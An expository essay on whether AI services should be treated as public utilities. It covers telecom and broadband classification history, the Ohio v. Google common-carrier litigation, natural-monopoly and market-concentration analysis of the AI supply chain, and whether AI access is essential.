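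Paul Baran, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, wanted narrower rules. His *The Coming Computer Utility* identifies the telephone network as the main obstacle. Computation was getting cheaper so fast that communication now cost more, and the law let a single company combine its traffic on an expensive line but stopped separate customers from sharing one. Baran proposed removing the advantage this gave large companies, letting systems exchange data freely, and licensing professionals to protect privacy.

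The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had regulated interstate telephone service since 1934, opened an inquiry in 1966 to decide where its authority should stop. Telephone companies had begun to sell data processing, and computer companies had begun to pass messages between customers, which resembled a telephone company's business. In 1971, the FCC concluded this inquiry, later known as the first Computer Inquiry, and left data processing unregulated because many companies sold it and new ones could enter easily. It allowed larger telephone companies to offer data processing only through separate subsidiaries, to prevent them from using money from captive telephone customers to undercut competitors.

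That decision left a problem with mixed services. The FCC had to judge case by case whether a service was mainly communication or mainly data processing, and this became harder as telephone networks came to rely on computers. In 1980, in the second inquiry, it drew a clearer line:

- A **basic** service moves the customer's information from one place to another without changing it. The network may use computers to route the message, as long as they do not alter what arrives.
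- An **enhanced** service uses a carrier's lines but does more. It may process what the customer sends, supply different information, or let the customer work with stored information.

For example, a bank that leased a line to send its accounts from a branch to head office bought a basic service. If it used the same line to have another company's computer calculate its payroll, the calculation was an enhanced service. Common-carrier rules applied to the line but not to the calculation.

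Utility law still helped the unregulated companies. A carrier that owned lines had to sell transmission to competing data processors on the same terms it gave its own subsidiary. A computer company could therefore reach customers through AT&T's network even while competing with AT&T.

Changes in technology then made much of the forecast wrong. By 1987, the end of the twenty years Drucker had given, companies had computers on their employees' desks. Metered computing returned in the 2000s as cloud computing, in which customers rent machines in remote data centres. Its sellers became very large without taking on a utility's duties.

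An AI model's answer would clearly be an enhanced service. The customer sends a question and receives text that did not exist before.

### Broadband: one service, two legal categories

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress wrote a version of the FCC's distinction into law. The Act defines a "telecommunications service" as one that transmits information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content. An "information service" offers a capability for things such as generating, storing, transforming or retrieving information. The Act treats providers of telecommunications services as common carriers, but not providers of information services. Congress did not say clearly whether connecting a household to the internet is a telecommunications service or an information service.

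In 2002 the FCC classified internet access over cable as an information service, because cable companies sold the connection together with features such as email. The Supreme Court upheld the classification in *Brand X* in 2005, because the majority found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable company to a pizzeria that delivers but denies that it offers delivery.

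The people who later wanted common-carrier status for broadband were mostly worried about unequal treatment. They feared that a broadband company would block or slow websites that competed with its own services, or charge websites for a faster route to customers. The FCC at first tried to ban these practices while still calling broadband an information service. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down the main rules because they imposed common-carrier duties on companies that the FCC had not classified as common carriers.

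So the FCC changed the classification:

| Year | Decision | Status of broadband |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FCC, 3–2 | Telecommunications service |
| 2017 | FCC, 3–2 | Information service |
| 2024 | FCC, 3–2 | Telecommunications service |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Information service |

All three votes followed party lines, with Democratic majorities choosing common-carrier status and a Republican majority removing it. The FCC expressly declined to set broadband prices in its 2015 order, though opponents still called the order utility regulation. The agency wanted equal treatment without most of the other rules that apply to an electricity company.

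The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ended the alternation on 2 January 2025. The Supreme Court had decided the year before that judges must determine the best reading of an unclear statute themselves and need not defer to an agency. The Sixth Circuit held that broadband is an information service because providers at least offer customers the capability to retrieve information stored elsewhere. The ruling will make it much harder for a future FCC majority to switch back unless Congress changes the law.

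Classifying broadband as an information service, as the companies wanted, did not protect them from every utility-like rule. New York passed a law in 2021 that requires broadband companies to offer low-income households a plan for as little as $15 a month. A federal appeals court upheld it in 2024, partly because the FCC had no power to block state price rules under the classification then in force.

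The category matters for AI too, because "generating" and "transforming" information come close to describing what a language model does. If a company that mostly carries other people's data is not a common carrier under the 1996 Act, a company that composes the answer has an even stronger case that it isn't one.

### Google Search: Ohio asks a court to decide

On 8 June 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a county court to declare Google's search engine a common carrier or public utility under existing law. The state wanted Google to stop favouring its own products in search results and to give competitors equal rights, but did not ask for money, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Files Landmark Lawsuit to Declare Google a Public Utility* (2021). Yost compared Google to the owner of a railroad or an electric company. Google replied that the state might as well call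 Walmart a utility because most people in a town bought their groceries there, as quoted in MediaPost's *Ohio AG Can Proceed With Claim*.

In May 2022 the county judge dismissed the public-utility claim. *Is Google's Search Engine a "Common Carrier"?* (Goldman, 2022) reproduces much of the order, with Goldman's scathing comments on the whole lawsuit. The judge pointed out that Ohio law excludes information services from the state utility commission's authority. The public had no legal right to demand a search engine. Although Ohio put Google's market share at 90%, users could switch to a competitor by typing a different address, and losing Google would be far less serious than losing the local water supply.

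But the judge let the common-carrier claim go forward, partly because of Google's stated mission to organise the world's information and make it "universally accessible and useful". The judge thought this might show that Google offered to serve the whole public. Altman's remark might help a plaintiff in the same way.

The slogan was not enough to win the case, and the same judge ruled for Google in August 2025 after both sides had gathered evidence. Goldman (2025) reports in *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)* that the judge found that internet providers carry information, while Google creates a new page of results for each user. Google also selected and ranked the results, so it did not treat everything alike.

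Ohio appealed. At the hearing in April 2026, presiding judge Andrew King asked whether a victory for the state could also open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026). The appeals court ruled for Google on 8 June, five years after the state sued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) prints long extracts from the ruling.

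Under Ohio's common law, a common carrier must transport other people's goods or passengers and offer to serve everyone alike. The appeals judges found that Google did neither. Ohio relied on *Munn v. Illinois*, the 1877 grain warehouse case, to argue that Google had become too important to go unregulated. The judges answered that *Munn* justified a legislature's power to regulate an important business but did not allow a court to regulate one on its own. They also saw likely conflicts with federal communications policy and the First Amendment, since Ohio wanted to control how Google selects and presents information.

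The judges also noted that courts traditionally ask whether a common carrier's rates are reasonable, and a search engine that is free to users has no rate to review. That reason would not help an AI company that charges by the token, because it has rates a court could review. The judges' main reasoning still favours AI companies, because a chatbot transforms its sources more than a page of search results does. Ohio's demand concerned what Google showed its users, so a rule about who may open an account would raise different questions.

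Yost left office before the ruling. In *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, Goldman (2026) guessed that the attorney general's office would not spend more on the case and joked that the next case might be about AI answers.

### Label, market or politics?

| Service | Who wanted utility treatment | Leading companies' position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Insull and many reformers | Insull sought it | Regulated monopoly |
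| Telephone | Vail and many business users | AT&T sought it | Regulated monopoly |
| Computing | Some forecasters | Computer companies opposed it | Unregulated |
| Broadband | Consumer groups and Democratic officials | Most providers opposed it | Information service |
| Google Search | Ohio's attorney general | Google opposed it | Not a common carrier |

The everyday comparison with a utility did not decide any of these cases. Some of the best-informed people in computing called it a utility, and the FCC still chose not to regulate it. Legal categories did matter. The FCC lost its broadband rules in 2014 because it had put the companies in the wrong category. These categories had force because Congress had defined them and attached duties to them.

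Market structure explains more than the label "utility" does. The FCC had good evidence of competition when it declined to regulate data processing. Yet Google's 90% share of search did not make it a utility, and electricity and telephone companies had competitors before commissions regulated them. Regulation and approved mergers then helped create the monopolies that regulators supervised, so monopoly was partly a result of regulation as well as a reason for it.

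The clearest pattern is that leaders of the two industries that became regulated monopolies asked for regulation because they wanted something in return, while companies in the other three resisted it. Five cases cannot establish a rule, and the Chicago grain warehouses are a counterexample, since their owners fought price regulation up to the Supreme Court and lost. A determined legislature can regulate an industry without its consent, but it is much easier to pass a law that the largest company supports.

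AI in 2026 most resembles the computer utility of the 1960s. In both cases, people in the field predicted that customers would pay by usage for a general-purpose service run on machines most of them could not afford. Several companies were competing, and the product kept changing while people debated how to regulate it. Greenberger worried about duplicated programming, and the cost of training several similar models is a close modern equivalent.

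The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. First, computer companies in the 1960s depended on telephone lines that the FCC already regulated, so the FCC could protect competition among them by controlling the terms of access. AI companies depend on chips and data centres, and no utility commission sets the terms on which they get them. Second, cheap small computers let customers do their own computing instead of buying it from a utility. Open-weight models offer a similar alternative for many tasks, but the most capable models still need data centres on a scale that few companies can afford.

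Altman's position resembles Insull's in that both ran companies that had to commit huge sums years before customers paid, and both promised that more investment would make the service cheap. But Insull offered to accept control of his prices in return for a protected territory, and Altman has proposed no such exchange. If AI companies someday ask the government to guarantee their investments or shield them from competitors, legislators would have the same reason to ask for control over prices and service as they had with electricity.

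## Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at lower total cost than two or more. Water supply is the usual example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay its own pipes. Tyler McNish would reserve utility regulation for natural monopolies, while Ganesh Sitaraman holds that other forms of limited competition can also justify it.

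Economists have mostly asked whether there is a natural monopoly in AI models, which cost a great deal to train and much less to run. The companies that supply chips, cloud computing and applications have different costs, so the answer may differ for them.

### The cost of a second firm

Economists write C(q) for the lowest cost of producing a quantity q. A market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms might divide the output,

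C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂).

The left side is the cost when one firm produces everything, and the right side is the cost when two firms share the work. The condition depends on costs, not on how many firms exist. Several firms may compete wastefully in a natural monopoly, and a single firm may control a market that isn't one because it holds a patent or bought its rivals.

Suppose that training a model costs $5 billion, running it costs $1 per million tokens, and customers want 10 billion units of a million tokens each. (OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, was handling about 8.5 billion such units a year in autumn 2026, based on weekly figures in Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026).) One firm would spend $5 billion on training and $10 billion on running the model. Two firms would together spend the same $10 billion on running their models, but each would spend $5 billion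 on training.

| Invented case | One firm | Two firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion units | $15 billion | $20 billion | 33% |
| 1,000 billion units | $1,005 billion | $1,010 billion | 0.5% |
| 1,000 billion units, training costs $500 billion | $1,500 billion | $2,000 billion | 33% |
| 10 billion units, running costs $0.10 a unit | $6 billion | $11 billion | 83% |

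One firm is cheaper than two in every row, so by the strict definition this market remains a natural monopoly however large it grows. But a second firm adds only a fixed training cost, which matters less as demand rises. In the second row, a 1% price increase by a monopolist would cost customers about $10 billion, twice the cost of the duplicate training.

Rising training costs can reverse this. In the third row, training costs and demand have both grown a hundredfold, and the second firm is as wasteful as it was at the start. Lower running costs can have the same effect. In the last row, they have fallen by nine-tenths but customers buy no more than before, so training makes up most of the total cost. The waste depends on how large the cost of training is compared with the total cost of running the models.

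The example assumes that both firms make identical models and that competition has no effect on progress. If competition leads to a better model, or to the same model sooner, customers get some benefit from paying for a second training run.

### The case for a single winner, and its revision

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable foundation models tend towards natural monopoly. (Foundation models are large models that companies can adapt to many tasks.) At the time, OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4. Vipra and Korinek disagreed with a recently leaked memo in which a senior Google engineer claimed that the market had no significant barriers to entry.

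The case for calling AI a natural monopoly began with its costs. GPT-4 cost an estimated $100 million or more to train, but each answer afterwards cost very little, so the average cost per answer fell as sales grew. The same model could plan a holiday or find errors in computer code, so it was cheaper for one company to serve many industries than for each industry to have its own model. The first companies to succeed could also secure scarce chips, private data and experienced engineers, and they had begun to keep their designs secret.

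The two economists thought it would in principle be most efficient for a single company to train the leading model, since others would only repeat the expense. But that company would have great market power, and they concluded that such producers "may need to be regulated akin to public utilities". They expected intense competition among less advanced models, because more engineers can build them and open-weight versions are available.

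Some lawyers and policy researchers held similar views. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) cite Narechania's earlier finding that machine learning has natural-monopoly characteristics even under narrow economic definitions. In 2024, RAND saw relevant characteristics of a natural monopoly in foundation models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

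By then, sixteen laboratories had models better than the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. On a popular ranking based on users' preferences, the best model had only about a 55% chance of beating the runner-up on a given request. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

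Korinek and Vipra kept their argument about costs but made the conclusion depend on whether training costs or the market grows faster, which they could not tell. As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer companies, but better models also enlarge the market. They also warned that fierce competition might not last. In many digital platform markets of the early 2000s, new companies kept entering and losses were heavy for years before one or a few survivors began to earn large profits.

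Sales have recently grown faster than costs. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that businesses' spending on deploying AI rose 5.4-fold in a year, to $177 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The computing figures cover more than training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the market has been moving away from natural monopoly.

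Menlo puts spending on model development at $102.5 billion a year, as 岳 (2026) reports in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. That is 58 cents for every dollar that businesses spend on deployment, which is much closer to the first row of the table than to the second. If one company could do this development for a third of the money, it would save about $68 billion a year. Customers would lose that entire benefit if the company then raised its prices by two-fifths.

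Growth in AI spending may also be slowing. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending rose by 1.65% in October among businesses that use Ramp, a platform for managing company spending. That rate amounts to about 22% a year. If development costs kept multiplying while sales grew that slowly, fewer companies could afford to stay at the frontier.

### How concentrated is the market for models?

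Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used this index to compare the layers of the AI industry and found models the least concentrated, based on each supplier's share of the tokens on OpenRouter. Menlo's figures for business spending on model APIs, the connections that let other software use the models, give a very different result.

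| Measure | Largest supplier | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | About 1,150 |
| Business API spending, 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | At least 2,770 |
| Business API spending, 2026 | Anthropic, 55% | At least 4,067 |

The last two scores come from squaring Menlo's shares for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In 2026 OpenAI had 31% and Google 9%.

Much of the difference comes from cheap open-weight models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July, and its users have chosen a service that makes it easy to try different models. Menlo surveyed large buyers, who spend most of their money on the most capable models. 岳 reports that open-weight models cost them an average of $0.13 per million tokens, against about $0.70 for closed ones. Customers who pay five times as much presumably do not consider the cheaper model a good substitute,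 so the spending figures better indicate how well competition protects them.

By that measure, a few companies dominate, but their positions are not secure. Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in a year. Korinek and Vipra reproduce figures in which OpenAI and its partner Microsoft together had 69% of the generative AI market at the end of 2023, while Anthropic was too small to list separately. The two studies define the market differently, but the change is too large for the definitions alone to explain. A natural monopolist would normally be harder to overtake.

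### Can customers leave?

Many businesses already buy from more than one AI company. In October, 44.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. So at least 28.6% paid both, which is at least half of those that bought AI. The share paying SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month, so a newcomer can still win customers quickly.

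A business that pays two suppliers may still need both, for example if it uses one for programming and the other for customer service. Replacing a model can also require rewriting instructions, repeating tests and changing the software around it. Good figures on how many businesses have switched models are hard to find.

Customers may find it harder to switch the software they use to build AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, than to switch models. In August, of the 162 companies that named a main platform for building agents, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Anthropic's share is far below its 55% share of API spending. The two surveys asked different companies, but they suggest that some businesses run one company's models on another's platform.

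Contracts seem to bind AI companies more than their customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has to pay for billions of dollars of computing power, while its customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company in this position has a strong reason to keep its customers happy. But a newcomer may have to take similar risks before it has any customers.

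Large customers have more bargaining power than small ones. About 1% of the businesses on Ramp provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from that group. Losing one of these large customers would hurt a supplier much more than losing a small shop.

### Falling prices and open-weight models

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, falls about 13-fold a year. Estimates vary with the test and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, and cites other research that found a yearly fall of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another.

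Better chips account for only a small part of the fall. The performance per dollar of AI chips improved by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*. Most of the fall must come from better methods, smaller models or lower profit margins.

Falling prices do not prove that competition is working, because a monopolist whose costs are falling also has reason to cut its price. How soon others can match a model is stronger evidence. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A company that charged a monopoly price for last year's abilities would soon lose customers to a model they could run themselves. The 2023 prediction of intense competition behind the frontier has held up well on this point.

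At the frontier, sellers have more control over their prices. In July 2026 Anthropic earned more than any competitor although its tokens cost more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. The average price of a token on Ramp fell by 21% in a month, yet the most capable models' share of spending rose slightly, to 69.5%. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so the 2024 description of companies barely covering their running costs no longer fits it.

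Open-weight models are gaining users without gaining much revenue. Their share of the tokens that US businesses use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. They can still limit the prices of closed models, since customers may threaten to move simple work to open-weight ones. However, Chinese models account for 89% of US businesses' spending on open-weight models, so American restrictions on Chinese models could weaken that limit.

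### Chips and cloud computing

Concentration is much higher among the companies that supply chips and the equipment to make them. Akimitsu's figures are mostly for 2025.

| Step | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Three firms, 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One firm, about 57% | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | One firm, about 86% | At least 7,396 |
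| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 |

AI accelerators are the specialised chips that train and run models. Akimitsu gives only a market share for them, and the minimum score in the table is that share squared. High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside the accelerator. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of the packaging that joins the two. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that print the finest circuits.

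Lithography is the part of the AI industry most likely to be a natural monopoly. The machines are very expensive to develop and only a few factories buy them, so a second maker would have to repeat that expense for a small number of sales. ASML's 100% share shows only that no other company makes the machines. Determining whether lithography is a natural monopoly would also require data on ASML's costs.

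Nvidia, the leading maker of accelerators, faces more competition. Korinek and Vipra report that analysts put its share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at 98% in early 2024. But Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and its partner Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. Amazon and Microsoft have also worked on their own chips. Very large customers can therefore partly avoid Nvidia by designing their own chips, an option small customers don't have.

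How much a dominant supplier can raise the price of AI depends on how much of the total cost its product accounts for. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by about 1%. Akimitsu applies this to gallium, a metal used in chips, of which China produces about 99%. The cost of gallium hardly affects the price of a chip, but losing the supply could stop production. Accelerators, by contrast, make up a large part of the cost of computing. Servers, the machines that contain them, account for 60% of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If servers became 10% more expensive, computing would cost about 6% more.

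Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman call the market highly concentrated, though its concentration score is below the level at which US agencies use that term. The score is based on revenue from all cloud services, so the market for AI computing alone may be more or less concentrated. Customers may also find it hard to switch cloud providers. In *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain*, Narechania recommends common technical standards to make switching cheaper.

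The high cost of data centres does not make cloud computing a natural monopoly. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. To double its capacity, a cloud company has to build a second one at roughly the same price, and a rival could build it instead. The total cost is therefore about the same whether one company runs both data centres or two companies run one each. Electric wires are different because a single set can serve a whole street.

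Large cloud companies may still get discounts or use their machines more fully. They also have an advantage because they already have sites with power. Akimitsu notes that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years to connect to the grid. A newcomer may therefore struggle to find enough power, however much money it has.

### Other sources of market power

A company can have power over its customers even if two firms could supply the market as cheaply as one.

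The network effects that gave early telephone companies so much power are weak in AI. Korinek and Vipra observe that a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when a neighbour signs up.

Data could have a stronger effect. If conversations with users improve a model, the most popular company can improve its model fastest and become more popular still. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the industry tends towards natural monopoly once new data improve AI enough relative to how quickly old data lose their value. But Korinek and Vipra don't think user data are the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that companies behind the leader can benefit more if each additional batch of data helps less than the one before.

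AI's use in AI research may matter more in the long run. Korinek and Vipra argued that a laboratory with a better internal model can develop its next model faster, and so might keep extending its lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was telling potential investors by October 2026 that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up AI development. If this process strongly favours whoever is ahead, one company could come to dominate the market even without a cost advantage. That had not happened by November, when the top two models in Epoch AI's overall ranking, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, came from different companies.

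Companies that operate in several layers can use their power in one to gain an advantage in another. Google makes chips, runs a cloud service, trains models and sells applications. A company like this could charge rivals more for computing or give its own applications earlier access to a new model. But it can also be more efficient, because separate suppliers with market power would each add a profit margin to the price.

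AI laboratories have expanded into applications. Sales of their coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, giving them about 70% of the market for coding applications, according to Menlo. The laboratories have not driven out other companies, whose sales of coding products grew 2.9-fold, to $10 billion. But a company that builds a coding product on a laboratory's model depends on a competitor for its most important input.

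### The answer for each layer

| Layer | Is it a natural monopoly? | How well does competition protect customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | No | Fairly well, unless the supplier of the model favours its own products |
| Models behind the frontier | Hardly, since matching them soon becomes cheap | Well |
| Frontier models | Possibly, if development costs outgrow sales | Partly, with two or three main suppliers |
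| Cloud computing | Probably not | Partly, with three large suppliers and costs of moving |
| AI accelerators | Unclear | Poorly for customers too small to design their own |
| Advanced lithography | Probably | Poorly, with a single supplier |

Frontier models are the hardest case because their costs resemble those of a natural monopoly, but the market has supported several companies and the lead has changed hands. A legislature that wanted to regulate them now would have a stronger argument from limited competition, as in Sitaraman's broader test, than from natural monopoly. Two or three suppliers might compete enough to keep improving their models but still charge more than they could in a market with many competitors.

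In AI, the strongest monopolies sell mainly to other large companies, while the companies that deal with the public face the most competition. Households and most businesses never buy a lithography machine or an accelerator. Traditional utilities, by contrast, sold directly to the people the law was meant to protect. ASML and TSMC are also outside the United States.

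## Is AI essential enough to guarantee everyone access?

A company with few competitors can do only limited harm if its customers can easily manage without its product. The case for utility rules depends on how badly people need AI as well as on how few companies sell it. A service is essential if it has no close substitute and going without it shuts a person or firm out of ordinary life or trade. Running water is essential because a family cannot stay in its home for long without it. Most households own a television, but it is not essential, because a family without one can still work, study and see a doctor.

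Even an essential service may not need a utility commission. People need food more than they need electricity, and the United States helps poor households buy food from supermarkets, which set their own prices. Universal service, in today's sense of affordable access for all, can therefore make sense in a competitive market.

### How widely people use AI

More than a billion people use AI, but most US businesses evidently still operate without it. About a quarter use it, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In the third quarter of that year, 53% of US employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

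The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the FCC to consider two questions, among others, when it decides which services deserve universal-service support: whether they are essential to education, public health or public safety, and whether a substantial majority of residential customers have chosen to subscribe. The Act does not cover AI, but its criteria offer a useful comparison. Gallup found that 16% of employees use AI daily, which is far from a substantial majority, though it asked about work rather than home life.

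A product can be essential to some users even when average use is low. Few people take insulin, for example, but those who do cannot go without it. More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, and some of them may depend on it heavily.

At home, AI mostly seems to save time. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study in which about 80% of households' online activity just before and after using ChatGPT was a search for information. People used ChatGPT while looking for jobs, fixing plumbing or explaining algebra to their children. They used to do these things by browsing the web, which is slower but still available. Households that did not use ChatGPT tended to be older and poorer, and they missed out on extra time for leisure browsing.

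### What people do when AI stops working

When ChatGPT failed in mid-2025, students, company founders and marketing teams scrambled for alternatives, according to Jansen, a researcher at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* quotes the view that workers move between AI tools so easily that they value reliability more than having the best model. These users may have needed AI, but not from any particular company.

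Switching was much harder on 3 September 2026. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian computer magazine Monitor, reports that Claude slowed badly at 15:23 local time and ChatGPT became unstable at 16:43. Both had problems for the next hour and a half, and Grok and Gemini failed the same afternoon. The magazine said that, surprisingly, the world did not stop. But an afternoon is too short to test whether something is essential, since most households could go that long without running water.

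Disruptions have become more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, of problem reports from American users. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the count rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the increase may come from user growth, because a service with more users gets more reports even if it fails no more often.

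In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a longer test. They asked ten frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without language models for four working days and to record in a diary each time they wanted to use one. All ten got through the four days, but they worked more slowly and some put tasks off until the study was over. One gave up organising information, and another stopped polishing emails written in English. The participants compared the experience to living without a dishwasher, a car or Google.

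Those comparisons suggest a serious inconvenience rather than exclusion from work, even though the researchers had chosen people who depended on AI more than most. But one student said she would not have taken part in a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study may therefore have missed the people, or the weeks, for which AI mattered most.

Software engineers gave similar accounts in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), mainly associating their dependence with the efficiency of routine work and saying they would take longer without AI. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on the December 2024 ChatGPT outage, found both emotional and practical reliance in Reddit discussions, although people who post about an outage are probably those who minded it.

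All this evidence concerns people who lost AI for a few hours or days. A guarantee of access would matter most to someone who lacks it for years while everyone else has it. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, imagines a taqueria owner in Texas called Maria. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer uses it to deny a claim and her largest competitor uses it to cut prices. Maria has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges. Frazier argues that she could lose her business because the others have better tools. One of the Korean participants made the same point, saying that he used to think using AI was cheating but now thought that anyone who didn't use it was the only one losing out.

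Maria is an invented example, and good evidence that people without AI are losing court cases or businesses is hard to find. But such losses are plausible. The internet became hard to live without once employers and public offices moved their forms online, and AI could become essential in the same way, even without better models, if schools, courts and employers start to assume that everyone has it. For now, AI looks essential to some kinds of work, but for most people it is a convenience that saves a good deal of time.

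### OpenAI's "Right to AI"

OpenAI has argued for universal access since before Sam Altman spoke of selling intelligence by the meter. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025) called AI a basic building block "akin to electricity or clean water" and wrote that nobody should be excluded from modern life because they cannot afford to take part. Lehane argued that useful, free AI tools should be widely available, but did not promise everyone the most advanced systems, and noted that most OpenAI users already pay nothing.

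Lehane also wanted people to be able to switch easily between AI products and take their data and preferences with them. The article makes this demand of large technology companies that favour their own AI on their platforms, but a general rule would bind OpenAI too. Easy switching would make customers less dependent on any one company, but it would not help people who cannot afford any of the products.

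OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) includes a "Right to AI" among its twenty proposals. The section asks governments to treat access to AI as "foundational for participation in the modern economy", and compares this to campaigns for literacy and to bringing electricity and the internet to remote places. A summary in OpenAI's newsletter, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, calls AI essential infrastructure that should be affordable and widespread, with training for those who need it. As in Lehane's article, the promise does not cover frontier models. A passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* says that taking part in the AI economy should not depend on "access to the most powerful models".

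*The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, by a university librarian, says this comes close to universal service. The paper says that workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and underserved communities should have access. If AI is infrastructure, the librarian argues, governments have a political obligation to keep it affordable and open to all.

People have a legal right to a service only if someone has a duty to provide it, as an Illinois electricity company does. OpenAI offers its proposals as a starting point for discussion and does not commit to supplying anyone. Whether the law should require AI companies to accept every customer is a separate question.

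OpenAI also has a reason for wide access that does not depend on AI being essential. Its *Built for broad benefit* argues that societies are more resilient when many people hold power, so a few institutions should not control most of AI's capability. The academic paper *Position* (2025) goes further, using "Right to AI" to mean a right to shape and govern the AI systems that affect people's lives, which a free account does not provide.

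### Who would pay for OpenAI's proposal

In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects that OpenAI wants governments to pay for its expansion. He points out that OpenAI's paper discusses schools, libraries and underserved communities before OpenAI asks for faster construction of the energy infrastructure that AI needs. OpenAI suggests investment credits and subsidies for that construction. Salvaggio adds that the communities in whose name OpenAI asks for help often bear the most direct burdens of data centres.

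OpenAI's paper is less one-sided than this suggests. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, is just as critical of OpenAI but reports that the company wants data centres to "pay their own way" so that households do not subsidise them. The two statements are compatible if households pay through their taxes instead of their electricity bills. OpenAI's paper also mentions equity stakes, which could give the public a share of the profits in return.

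*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* makes a related objection to the comparison with rural electrification. In the 1930s, private companies had left most American farms without power. According to the essay, the government responded by getting power lines built rather than handing out credits to spend at the existing companies. (It mostly lent money to cooperatives that built and owned the lines.) Farmers ended up with their own network, whereas subsidised access to ChatGPT would leave users as customers of OpenAI.

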